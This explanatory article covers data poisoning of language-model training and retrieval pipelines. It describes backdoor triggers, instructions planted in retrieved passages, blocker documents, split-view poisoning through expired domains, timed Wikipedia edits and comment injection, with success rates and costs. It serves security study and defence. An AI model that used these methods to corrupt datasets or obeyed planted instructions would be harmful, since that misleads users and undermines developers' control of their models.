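# Data poisoning in training and retrieval pipelines: why integrity defences differ from availability defences

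## What do training and retrieval pipelines take in, and who can change it?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data it uses. The attacker changes the data rather than the software, for example by publishing a false claim on a web page and waiting for the system's operator to collect the page. A *poisoned document* is a text or image created or altered to change a model's behaviour or a retrieval system's answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, are vulnerable because their developers gather text from millions of places and can read almost none of it.

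Text reaches a language model by two routes, training and retrieval. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to fit a large collection of text, and the finished model runs without that collection. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software fetches documents from a store when someone asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that the store's owner can edit it at any time, which changes the answers without any retraining.

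Some poisoned documents make a model repeat a false claim. Others plant a *backdoor*, behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a particular input, the *trigger*, is present. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the attacker's chosen label. In text, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and the model seems normal to a tester who never types it.

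### Integrity and availability

Security engineers divide information security into three pillars: confidentiality, integrity and availability (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020, *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events*). Confidentiality concerns who may read the data and matters little for poisoning. NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* begins with "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and its entry for *availability* begins with "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". The familiar attack on availability is denial of service, in which an attacker blocks authorised users from a system or slows it down, often by flooding it with traffic.

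Integrity has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines data integrity as the property that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost without authorisation or by accident. Shirey explicitly excludes the correctness of the information and the trustworthiness of its source, which he calls correctness integrity and source integrity. Under this definition, a website owner who posts a falsehood on his own site has not violated data integrity, because the file is as its authorised author left it.

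Most of the definitions of integrity that NIST has collected follow the narrow sense, but one from satellite navigation and timing defines it as a measure of the trust that users can place in the correctness of the information. For AI systems, Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" to mean that an attacker makes the system produce output that serves the attacker's objective. Poisoning needs the wider sense, because adding one false page to a collection changes the information it contains even if every file is intact. An *integrity attack* changes the content of stored data while the system that stores it keeps running.

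### From a web page to a trained model

Suppose a sailing club publishes a page on servicing inflatable life jackets, advising readers to replace the gas cylinder every three years. At publication, the club controls the page's content, and no model developer checks it because none knows the page exists.

Some weeks later a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of what it finds, fetches the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that anyone can download for free, instead of crawling the whole web themselves. A crawler checks only whether the server answered and whether the site's robots.txt file (a notice to automated visitors) permits the visit. The archive comes out in dated *snapshots*, fixed copies of changing content taken at one time and used afterwards. If the club corrects an error the next day, the snapshot still contains the error.

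The next steps differ between developers mostly in detail. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing Common Crawl for training, describes the core design of existing pipelines as largely homogeneous. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the institute also released the data and code. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, running to the end of 2024, and processed them in these stages.

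**Text extraction.** A program strips out the page's code and keeps the main text. The life-jacket page loses its menus and keeps its advice.

**Filtering.** The pipeline drops pages whose addresses are on a block list of spam and adult sites. It then drops pages that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves, or contain common spam phrases, as well as pages that a language classifier does not recognise as English. These rules and some sentence-level ones cut the number of documents from 252.6 billion to 38.8 billion.

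**Deduplication.** The web holds many copies of the same text, and training on repeated copies is wasteful. To find exact copies, the pipeline computes a *cryptographic hash* of each document, a short fixed-length string calculated from the content that changes if even one character does. Constructing two different documents with the same hash is impractical, so equal hashes mean identical documents. This step removed 67% of the Olmo 3 pool. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports the same procedure with the standard hash function SHA-256, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues then looked for near-copies, such as articles that appear on several sites under different headers, and kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster. A last pass deleted long repeated passages within and across the remaining documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

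**Quality scoring** is the step that comes closest to judging what a page says. The developers trained a small classifier on examples of good text (instruction data, plain-language explanations, conversations with chatbots) and on a sample of ordinary web text. A page scores well if it resembles the good examples. The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 bands by score. They left low-scoring bands out of the final mix and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times. A clearly written page with a false number can therefore appear in the training data more often than a clumsy page with the correct number.

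The *pretraining* mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Web pages supplied 76.1% of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and code from GitHub 6.9%, with mathematical web pages and papers making up nearly all the rest. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%, from a copy dated March 2023.

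Other developers add checks. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a block list of known malicious domains, a classifier for sensitive content, and two quality filters built from language models. *CORTEX* (2026) compares web-corpus pipelines on qualities that include factual accuracy, but none of the Olmo 3 steps above compares a page's claims with anything outside the page.

After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through *midtraining* on a further 100 billion tokens, selected or generated to improve particular skills. Multiple-choice questions that a language model had rewritten from public posts and comments on academically relevant Reddit forums made up 5.9% of this mix. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant, typically using example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers to compare, and tasks with a reward for success. Developers generate some of these examples with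 other models and buy or collect others from people. For tasks such as arithmetic and code, a program can check the model's answer against a stored solution or a set of tests. Such checks of correctness are rare in the training pipeline, and they are only as reliable as the stored solution.

### From a document to an answer

Suppose a shop selling sailing equipment runs a help assistant, and an employee saves the club's page in the folder the assistant draws its answers from.

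In the first step, *ingestion*, software opens the file, extracts the text and records where it came from. The usual checks are that the software can read the file type, that the file is not too large, and that the person who saved it had permission to write to the folder. The software then splits the text into passages, commonly of a few sentences or paragraphs, because a whole manual is too large a unit for precise search. The sentence about the cylinder ends up in a passage with the sentences around it and may be separated from the heading that showed which jacket it concerned.

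Next, a separate model, the encoder, turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a point or direction in space. The encoder's training places texts on similar subjects close together. An index stores the embeddings so that software can search them quickly. When a customer asks how often to replace a cylinder, the encoder turns the question into an embedding too, and the system compares it with those in the index. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, use the common measure, cosine similarity:

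s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a passage. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

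*Top-k retrieval* means taking the k passages with the highest scores. Kumar and colleagues set k to 5. Some systems rank by shared words instead of embeddings, or combine the two methods. The software then places the k passages in the model's input beside the question, and the model writes an answer. With k set to 5, the answer depends on only five retrieved passages, even if the store holds a million.

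At this last step, the model receives everything as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. A planted passage can therefore contain instructions for the model as well as a false statement for the customer.

### Who can write where

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish two attacker capabilities, neither of which requires breaking into a system. *Training data control* is the ability to insert or modify training samples, and *resource control* is the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model takes in while running.

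| Point in the pipeline | Who can write there | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | The site's owner | A website |
| Somebody else's web page | Commenters and forum members | An account, and on some sites not even that |
| A wiki | Any editor | An edit that survives until the snapshot |
| A web address on a published list of training data | The buyer of a domain whose registration has lapsed | The price of the domain |
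| The stored archive or the processed corpus | Staff of the crawler's operator or the developer; an intruder with their access | Write access to storage |
| Post-training examples and ratings | Contractors, crowd workers, users who give feedback | A job or an account |
| A retrieval store | Employees, suppliers, customers whose messages go into it; anyone at all, if it covers the open web | Permission to put a document where the indexing software looks |

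Most people who can write text that enters a pipeline do not set the rules for what it accepts. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, assign the stages of the training route to different parties: site owners decide whether outsiders can post on a page, the crawler's operator decides what to capture, and the model developer decides what to filter. An outside attacker can post text but has almost no direct control over these decisions. No single defender sees the whole route. The developer cannot tell from an archived page which sentences came from the owner and which from a stranger, and a site's webmaster does not know which models will learn from its pages.

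Unlike the others in the table, insiders can bypass the filters. An employee who can write to the processed corpus adds text after the block lists, language rules and quality scores have been applied, and one who can write directly to a retrieval index avoids them too. Contractors fall somewhere between insiders and the rest, because their examples usually pass some review, but each example belongs to a far smaller collection than a web page does.

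### Why a false document passes the checks

Suppose somebody with access to the club's page changes "three years" to "ten years". The page's word count, language and address stay the same. The block list and the rules on length, symbols and repetition give the same result for both versions, and the quality classifier, which scores how well a page explains things, has almost no basis for distinguishing them. An operator monitoring the data flow sees one page arrive on schedule, at the expected size.

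Deduplication does not remove the altered page and could remove the original. The altered page has a new hash, so exact matching treats it as a new document. If near-duplicate matching groups it with the original, the Olmo 3 rule keeps the version the crawler fetched last, which would be the false one.

Hashes can also be used to check downloads. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that a dataset's provider publish the hashes of its files so that anyone who downloads them can verify the copies. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the provider hashed. If someone changed the page before the provider hashed the file, the hash will match the false version.

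A *digital signature* also proves who vouched for the data. The signer computes it from the data with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. As Shirey explains, no one can forge it without the private key. But a signature can be valid even when the data is wrong, as when a club secretary signs a page with the wrong interval on it, by mistake or on purpose.

Retrieval has the same weakness. The true passage and the false one are about the same object and answer the same question, so their embeddings lie close together and both score well against the customer's query. Kumar and colleagues point out that reranking, a common second sorting of the retrieved passages by relevance, cannot flag a passage that is both highly relevant and poisoned, because it measures only similarity to the question.

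The page's text alone can't establish whether it is right about how long a gas cylinder stays safe. A check could catch the change only by comparing the page with another source, such as the manufacturer's manual, last year's copy of the page, or a person who services life jackets.

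## How does an attack on integrity differ from an attack on availability?

Changing "three years" to "ten years" on the sailing club's page is an attack on integrity. The shop's assistant still answers at its usual speed, but its answer about gas cylinders is wrong. Sending the assistant a million junk questions an hour is denial of service, an attack on availability. Customers wait or get an error message, but the passages in the store stay correct.

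Machine-learning researchers also use "availability attack" to mean corrupting a model's training data until its predictions are too poor to use. The attacker doesn't flood the computers running the model with traffic, and they stay up. A clearer name is *availability poisoning*.

### Two meanings of availability

The machine-learning usage goes back to a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of an intrusion detection system that learns to classify network traffic as normal or hostile. A false negative lets hostile traffic through, and a false positive raises the alarm over harmless traffic. In the paper's scheme, an integrity attack gets an intrusion classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable, and its administrators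 may have to switch it off.

The scheme sorted attacks in two other ways. A *causative* attack changes the training data, while an *exploratory* attack acts only on the trained system. A *targeted* attack aims at one or a few inputs, while an *indiscriminate* attack aims at a broad class of them. All combinations of the three distinctions are possible, which gives eight types of attack.

Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) kept this structure but redefined availability attacks as those that cause denial of service, usually through false positives. Its example is a spam filter that learns from the words in past messages. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer planning to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message made of nearly the same words in another order. The filter learns that these words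 are innocent and later lets the sales pitch through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer mixes ordinary words into obvious spam, so the filter starts blocking ordinary mail.

They also count plain flooding as an attack on availability. In one example, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages, automatic holiday replies and angry responses. They wrote that almost any conventional denial-of-service attack belongs in the same category. Grouping a mistrained filter with a flooded inbox makes sense when the model controls which messages get through, because the person waiting for an email misses it either way. The grouping works less well for a language model, whose errors usually mislead people instead of denying them access.

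Vassilev and colleagues, in the NIST taxonomy, define an *availability breakdown* as a disruption of people's ability to get timely and reliable access to an AI system's outputs or functions. That is close to the general security definition. They leave attacks on the platform that runs a model to ordinary cybersecurity, so most floods fall outside their taxonomy. One attack on computing resources that they do include is the *energy-latency attack*, in which the attacker sends inputs that make the model do far more computation than usual. They divide the poisoning of training data by its effect on the model:

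- *Availability poisoning* typically degrades the model indiscriminately, on all inputs, which effectively prevents its use.
- *Targeted poisoning* changes the model's prediction on a small number of inputs that the attacker has picked.
- *Backdoor poisoning* makes the model carry out a behaviour of the attacker's choice when an input contains the trigger.

They count targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations.

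The 2010 Berkeley scheme separates integrity attacks from availability attacks by the kind of error they cause, while NIST separates them by how broad the damage is. Suppose a company poisons a customer's spam filter so that it blocks one email, a competitor's bid. Under the Berkeley scheme this is a targeted availability attack, because a legitimate message fails to arrive. Under NIST's definitions it is targeted poisoning, which is an integrity violation.

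Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack on a detector that guards an industrial plant as availability poisoning. The operators retrain the detector on recent sensor readings to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to miss a real attack later. Under the Berkeley definitions, that miss is a false negative, which makes this an integrity attack. Readers of machine-learning papers have to check whether "availability attack" means that a service stopped responding or that a model got worse.

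### Means and effect

Attacks can be classified separately by their means and their effect. An attacker can use volume or content, and the result can be loss of service or wrong output.

| Means | Loss of service | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Replies to a forged spam campaign bury the victim's inbox | A flood on the club's website keeps a crawler from fetching a corrected page, so an assistant goes on quoting the old error |
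| Content | Doctored messages train a spam filter to block most legitimate mail | A changed number on the club's page makes an assistant give the wrong servicing interval |

Volume alone is a poor way to produce a wrong output. A flood can keep an old error in place or block access to a source, but it can't put the false "ten years" on a page. An attacker who publishes the false interval on a thousand websites also uses volume, but the harm depends on the false statement in each copy.

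Attackers can use the same content-based techniques against integrity or availability, depending on their goal. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues list data poisoning under both categories, along with prompt injection, which plants instructions in text that the model will read.

Crawler *tarpits* are harder to classify. A tarpit is a program on a website that generates junk pages whose links all lead to more generated pages, so a crawler that follows them never reaches the end. Many tarpits also send each page slowly to tie up the crawler's connection. Site owners use them mainly against crawlers that ignore robots.txt. Nepenthes, a free tarpit program released in January 2025, can fill its pages with babble from a Markov chain, a simple statistical text generator. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced a similar trap two months later, but its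 generated pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site.

A tarpit causes loss of service, mostly through volume, because the crawler spends time and storage on junk and collects fewer real pages. Unlike in an ordinary flood, the crawler requests every page itself, and a cap on the number of pages per site limits the damage. Some of the junk text could still end up in a training corpus, although filters for repetition, language and quality would probably remove much of it. If the site owner replaced the junk with fluent pages that repeated one false claim, the tarpit would become a poisoning attack, and the pages the crawler collected before reaching its cap would still contain the claim.

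A *blocker document* is text planted in a retrieval store to make the system refuse to answer. It works through content, and its effect is loss of service. The server still responds promptly, and a refusal looks like a normal reply. Vassilev and colleagues describe related attacks in which the planted text contains instructions that forbid the model to use its search tool or give it a long task to finish before it answers. They classify these as availability attacks because of their effect. Extra server capacity would not remove the planted text, so the operator still has to find and delete it.

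Some backdoors make a model write gibberish when the trigger appears in a prompt. Researchers often call this denial of service. Like availability poisoning, it makes the model useless, but only for prompts that contain the trigger. Other prompts get normal answers, including those in a developer's routine tests, so the attack is as hard to notice as a targeted one.

When choosing a defence, how an attack works matters more than its effect. Limiting traffic can reduce a flood of requests, but it won't stop a single accepted document from causing a false answer or a refusal. Blocker documents and gibberish backdoors are therefore integrity attacks in the systems sense, even though they deny people a service.

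### What the operator can see

During a flood of requests, the queue grows, replies slow down and errors increase. Ordinary server software records all three, and an operator can set an alarm on any of them. A poisoned document can leave all three unchanged, so the operator has to measure output quality to notice it. The usual quality measures detect broad damage much better than narrow damage.

Barreno and colleagues showed the difference in their 2010 experiments with SpamBayes, a free spam filter. They trained it on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and let the attacker supply 1% of the training data, or roughly ten messages. In the *dictionary attack*, those messages contained long lists of ordinary words to make the filter associate those words with spam. Without an attack, the filter passed 97% of legitimate mail. With the most damaging word list, it passed 4.6%, marked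 83% as spam and put the rest in an "unsure" category, a failure any user would notice.

In the *focused attack*, the messages contained words from one particular email the attacker wanted to block. When the attacker guessed every word in that email, the filter marked it as spam in 86% of cases and as unsure in the other 14%. The recipient would have little reason to suspect anything, because they would probably not know the email had been sent.

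The researchers then tried to catch both attacks by testing how each new message affected the filter's accuracy. They trained the filter with and without the message, compared the two versions on a set of messages with known labels, and rejected the message if it clearly made the filter less accurate. The test rejected every dictionary message. It rejected only 7% of focused messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. With the test in place, 66% of the targets whose words had all been guessed still went to spam. Barreno and colleagues think the difference probably arises because a dictionary attack affects many kinds of message, so some of the damage shows up in the labelled set, whereas a focused attack affects one future email that may resemble nothing in that set.

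SpamBayes is a simple word-based filter and far from a modern language model, but the statistical problem is general. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 questions and it gets 90% of them right. The standard error, a measure of how much that score would vary with a different random sample of questions, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points. An attack that spoils one answer in the test lowers the score by 0.01 points, thirty times less. If the test has no question about gas cylinders, the score doesn't move at all. Comparing the answers one by one could reveal a spoiled answer, but retraining changes other answers too, and somebody would have to work out which changes were suspicious.

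Vassilev and colleagues similarly say that standard performance measures usually reveal availability poisoning, but they describe targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging to defend against". Systems that keep learning while in use are an exception, because gradual attacks on them may be difficult to detect, as Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006. An operator who expects the data to drift has no obvious point at which to call the drift an attack.

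### How long the harm lasts and what it costs

An attack on availability, such as a traffic flood, does most of its harm while it lasts. Once it stops, the backlog clears and people can use the service again, usually with the same data as before. The harm from data poisoning, which attacks integrity, can continue after the attacker has gone. A retrieval system can keep returning a poisoned document until someone removes it, and a model trained on that document can keep the behaviour it learned after the original page is gone, so defenders have to clean up as well as stop the attack, and the cleanup is often harder.

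Vassilev and colleagues note that attacks during training typically take effect once the model is in use. This delay makes it difficult to connect cause and effect. A developer investigating a strange answer may have to look for a page that a crawler collected months earlier, whereas the operator of a flooded service can start with the last hour's traffic.

Stopping the attacker usually ends a flood of traffic, but it doesn't remove poisoned documents already in the pipeline. There are exceptions. A flood that keeps a website offline on the day a crawler visits may leave a permanent gap in that snapshot, and a false wiki edit has no effect on training if volunteers undo it before the snapshot.

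The attacker's costs differ in a similar way. If a flood costs c dollars an hour, keeping a service down for 30 days costs 720c dollars, plus anything the attacker spends to overcome the operator's countermeasures. The cost of publishing a false page does not depend on how many times a model later repeats the claim.

Ruining a model's accuracy across the board generally takes more data than changing one answer. A theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, which Barreno and colleagues include in their survey, gives a sense of the scale for classifiers. Let ε be the highest error rate that the developer will accept, and β the share of training examples that the attacker controls completely. In general, the attacker can prevent the learner from reliably meeting its target if

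β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target of at most 10% errors, that is 0.10/1.10, or about 9% of the examples. The result assumes an attacker who picks the worst possible examples, and it does not carry over directly to language models. Smaller attacks can still make a vulnerable learner fail, as SpamBayes did with 1% of its data poisoned.

Targeted attacks can need less data but more knowledge. The attacker has to anticipate the question or email they want to affect, and some published methods assume full knowledge of the model and its training data. Poisoners also get little feedback. Someone flooding a website can check whether it loads, but someone who posts a false page may never learn whether a developer used it.

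### Flooding and poisoning in the Domain Name System

Network engineers have long dealt with both kinds of attack in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. To look up a name, a computer sends it to a *resolver*, often one that its internet provider runs. The resolver gets the address from the *authoritative server*, which holds the domain owner's official records. It then caches the address for a set time so that it can answer later requests for the same name immediately.

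In a DNS flood, the attacker sends DNS servers more traffic than they can handle. On 21 October 2016, attackers used a network of hijacked cameras and other household devices to flood Dyn, a company that provided DNS for Twitter, Netflix and many other sites. Many people could not reach those sites for parts of the day, although the sites were running and their DNS records were correct. Dyn restored service the same day.

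In *DNS cache poisoning*, the attacker gets a resolver to store a false address for a domain name. One method is to send forged replies to the resolver's query. A forged reply must arrive before the real one and match the query's identification number, which is one of 65,536 possible values. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed how an attacker could repeat the attempt as often as necessary. Software makers responded by also randomising the network port from which resolvers send queries, which made a correct guess far less likely. The attacker may need to send many forged replies, but the lasting harm comes from the one that the resolver accepts. Until the false entry expires, everyone who asks that resolver for that name gets the attacker's address, at normal speed.

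DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to DNS, lets a domain's owner digitally sign the domain's records. The resolver checks that the owner's public key is genuine by following a chain of signed records up to the root of the DNS, whose key it already has. A resolver that checks signatures rejects the false address because the attacker cannot forge the owner's signature.

None of this helps a server receiving more queries than it can answer. The signature shows that a reply is authentic, but the problem during a flood is that no reply arrives. DNSSEC can add to the load, because signed replies are longer and take work to verify. Its 2005 specification states that it does not protect against denial of service.

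Operators handle floods of traffic with spare capacity, servers in many locations and rate limits. These measures don't correct a false DNS record, so a resolver with more capacity gives the wrong address to more people.

In DNS, each domain has an owner with the authority to decide its address, so a resolver can treat a validly signed record as the right answer unless someone has taken over the owner's account or stolen the key. Training and retrieval pipelines lack this advantage because nobody has that authority over most claims on the web.

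## How does poisoned content get into a training corpus?

An outsider can poison a training corpus only if the developer's software collects the altered text or images. Researchers studying poisoning used to mostly skip this step. They assumed that the attacker could already alter the data, and then measured the damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined the step itself in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They describe how an outsider could get altered data into a large dataset by buying lapsed web domains, or by editing Wikipedia shortly before the site copies its articles for release. Graf and colleagues have since measured a third method, posting comments on other people's websites.

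### Split-view poisoning

The maintainers of some of the largest image datasets publish a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images themselves. Anyone training a model on the dataset downloads the images from the original websites. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 408 million addresses and captions. Maintainers do this because the images would take up too much storage, or because privacy or copyright concerns stop them from distributing copies.

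When a dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses, the content at those addresses can change after the list is published. Suppose the list includes a photograph of a life jacket from a sailing club's website, and the club later stops renewing its domain. Somebody else buys the domain and serves a different picture at the same address. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new picture, still captioned "inflatable life jacket". Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. A hash of each original image would expose the swap, but eight of the ten datasets they studied had no such hashes.

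Three of those ten datasets were collections of faces from 2010 to 2015, and the other seven were collections of captioned images from 2018 to 2022. In May and August 2022, the researchers looked up every domain in the datasets and counted a domain as expired if none of the lookups found a record for it. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, released in 2022, to 6.48% in PubFig, a list of celebrity photographs from 2010. Not all of these domains were for sale. In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05% of the dataset's images.

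At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but a new dataset can be vulnerable on the day it is released. COYO-700M's maintainers took nearly a year to collect its list of images. When they released it on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of the images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000.

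Buying a domain affects only the people who download the dataset afterwards, and many of these datasets were years old. To find out whether anyone still downloaded them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning only an error message. The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary crawlers. The researchers counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on that dataset's six purchased domains, with at least one from each, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for listed images. They counted over 800 downloads in six months. The true number is probably higher, since this method misses anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses.

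Earlier poisoning experiments had let the attacker choose both the image and its caption, on datasets a hundred times smaller than LAION-400M. Someone who buys a domain can change only the image, because the caption is in the maintainer's list. The researchers therefore picked captions in LAION-400M that suited their purpose and belonged to images on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced 1,000 of those images, or about one in every 400,000 images in the dataset, and used it to train a model that learns to match images with text.

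The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the goal was to make the model give one particular image a false label of the attacker's choice. It succeeded more than 90% of the time when the goal was to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion classify a particular image as unsafe.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original images. It belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

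In LAION-400M, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one image that no longer matched the original. The researchers checked a few thousand of these domains and found nothing malicious. This does not rule out an attack, because they could check only a small fraction of the domains, and harmless changes are so common that a malicious one would be easy to miss.

Split-view poisoning works only on datasets that store links to content rather than the content itself. Common Crawl stores the pages, so someone who buys an expired domain can't alter the snapshots already taken of it. They can only publish new content there and hope the next crawl collects it, as they could on any website they own.

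### Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site. It publishes regular snapshots of its articles instead, and developers train on those. Editors reverse most vandalism on the live site, often within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever version of an article was live when the copying software reached it. In *frontrunning*, the attacker times a false edit so that the software copies the article before anyone reverses the change. The false version then stays in that snapshot permanently, even after the live article is corrected.

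The attacker has to know roughly when the snapshot software will copy a given article. At the time of the study, Wikipedia copied its English edition twice a month, on fixed dates. Each snapshot took nearly a day, but the software went through the articles in a fixed order and at about the same pace each time. Carlini and colleagues used the public record of edits to work out when earlier snapshots had copied each article, and predicted the next time from that. Most of their predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

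They then measured how quickly editors reversed changes between January 2021 and June 2022, and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. A false edit can fail because the attacker makes it after the software has copied the article, or so early that somebody has time to undo it first. Allowing for both risks, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. This is well below 32% because they treated an edit as too late whenever it might have been.

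The 6.5% is an average over all articles, so it is also a rough estimate of the chance that a single well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. Someone who made one such edit to each of 1,000 articles could expect about 65 of the edits to be included.

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found that 22 had a higher share of exposed articles than English. Across the 35, the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A smaller edition takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so its timing is easier to predict.

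The researchers made no false edits, and their estimates describe what an attacker could do more than what would be likely to happen. The estimates leave out Wikipedia's edit limits and bans, which would probably stop anyone from vandalising thousands of articles in a day. The researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight. However, they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a single article can try again. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Copying the articles in random order, or delaying a snapshot until editors have reviewed recent changes, would make the attack harder.

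Frontrunning matters more when a larger share of a corpus comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the training words for BERT, a Google language model from 2018, but only a tiny share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Non-English datasets tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones, and many non-English editions of Wikipedia are also easier to poison.

### Comments on other people's websites

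Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection from which Olmo 3's developers drew their pretraining data, and Wikipedia for only 0.067%. Ordinary websites therefore give an attacker a far larger target than Wikipedia does. Many of them let visitors comment, and a crawler saves the comments along with the article.

The commenter controls neither the crawl nor the filters, so success is a matter of probability. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate it:

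P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

A page is *injectable* if an outsider can place text on it. The text is *captured* if it remains after a crawler saves the page and a program extracts the readable part. The page is *not filtered* if it then passes the developer's filters. Each probability applies only to pages that passed the earlier steps.

For the first figure, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot made late in 2025 and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They obtained the other two by simulation, to avoid spamming real websites. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced real comments with short questions and answers of their own, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the kind of text extraction and filtering used for Dolma 3. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the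 pages with surviving comments passed the filters. The product is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%, about one page in 740. (The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher figure, 0.15%.)

An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the corpus has to try about n/p pages, where p is this probability. Graf and colleagues set n at 250, the number of documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in language models in 2025. With p at 0.0013, the attacker has to try roughly 190,000 pages, or 186,000 with less rounding. The table shows what happens to those 186,000 pages during the process.

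| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker tries a page | | 186,000 |
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,300 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,500 |
| The page passes the rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 530 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

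Most of the 190,000 attempts would fail at the first step because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped those pages would have to post only about 6,300 comments.

But the 3.4% includes sites that require an account. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, only 84,429, or 23%, appeared to let visitors post without one. If comments on those pages survive at the same rate as on the others, an attacker without accounts has about a 0.03% chance of success per page and needs around 820,000 pages. That is still within the 100,000 to 1 million pages that Graf and colleagues consider feasible for automated commenting.

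The planted text hardly affected whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted ones 5.5%, a difference the researchers do not regard as significant. The filters are applied to a page as a whole, and 37 words make little difference to a long article. For the same reason, an attacker gains little from polishing the comment. The researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not improve significantly.

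Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach 0.13%, so the calculation for 250 documents is a better guide to what one person could do.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training. The researchers also tested this rephrasing on more than 250 poisoned documents of each type. Claims that one company's products were better than a competitor's survived in 65.3% of the documents. Strings of random characters, planted to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in only 1.2%. In documents meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70.0%, but the backdoor's trigger survived in only 6.7%. Rephrasing therefore removes most odd-looking strings but keeps most fluent false statements,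 because a good paraphrase preserves what the text claims.

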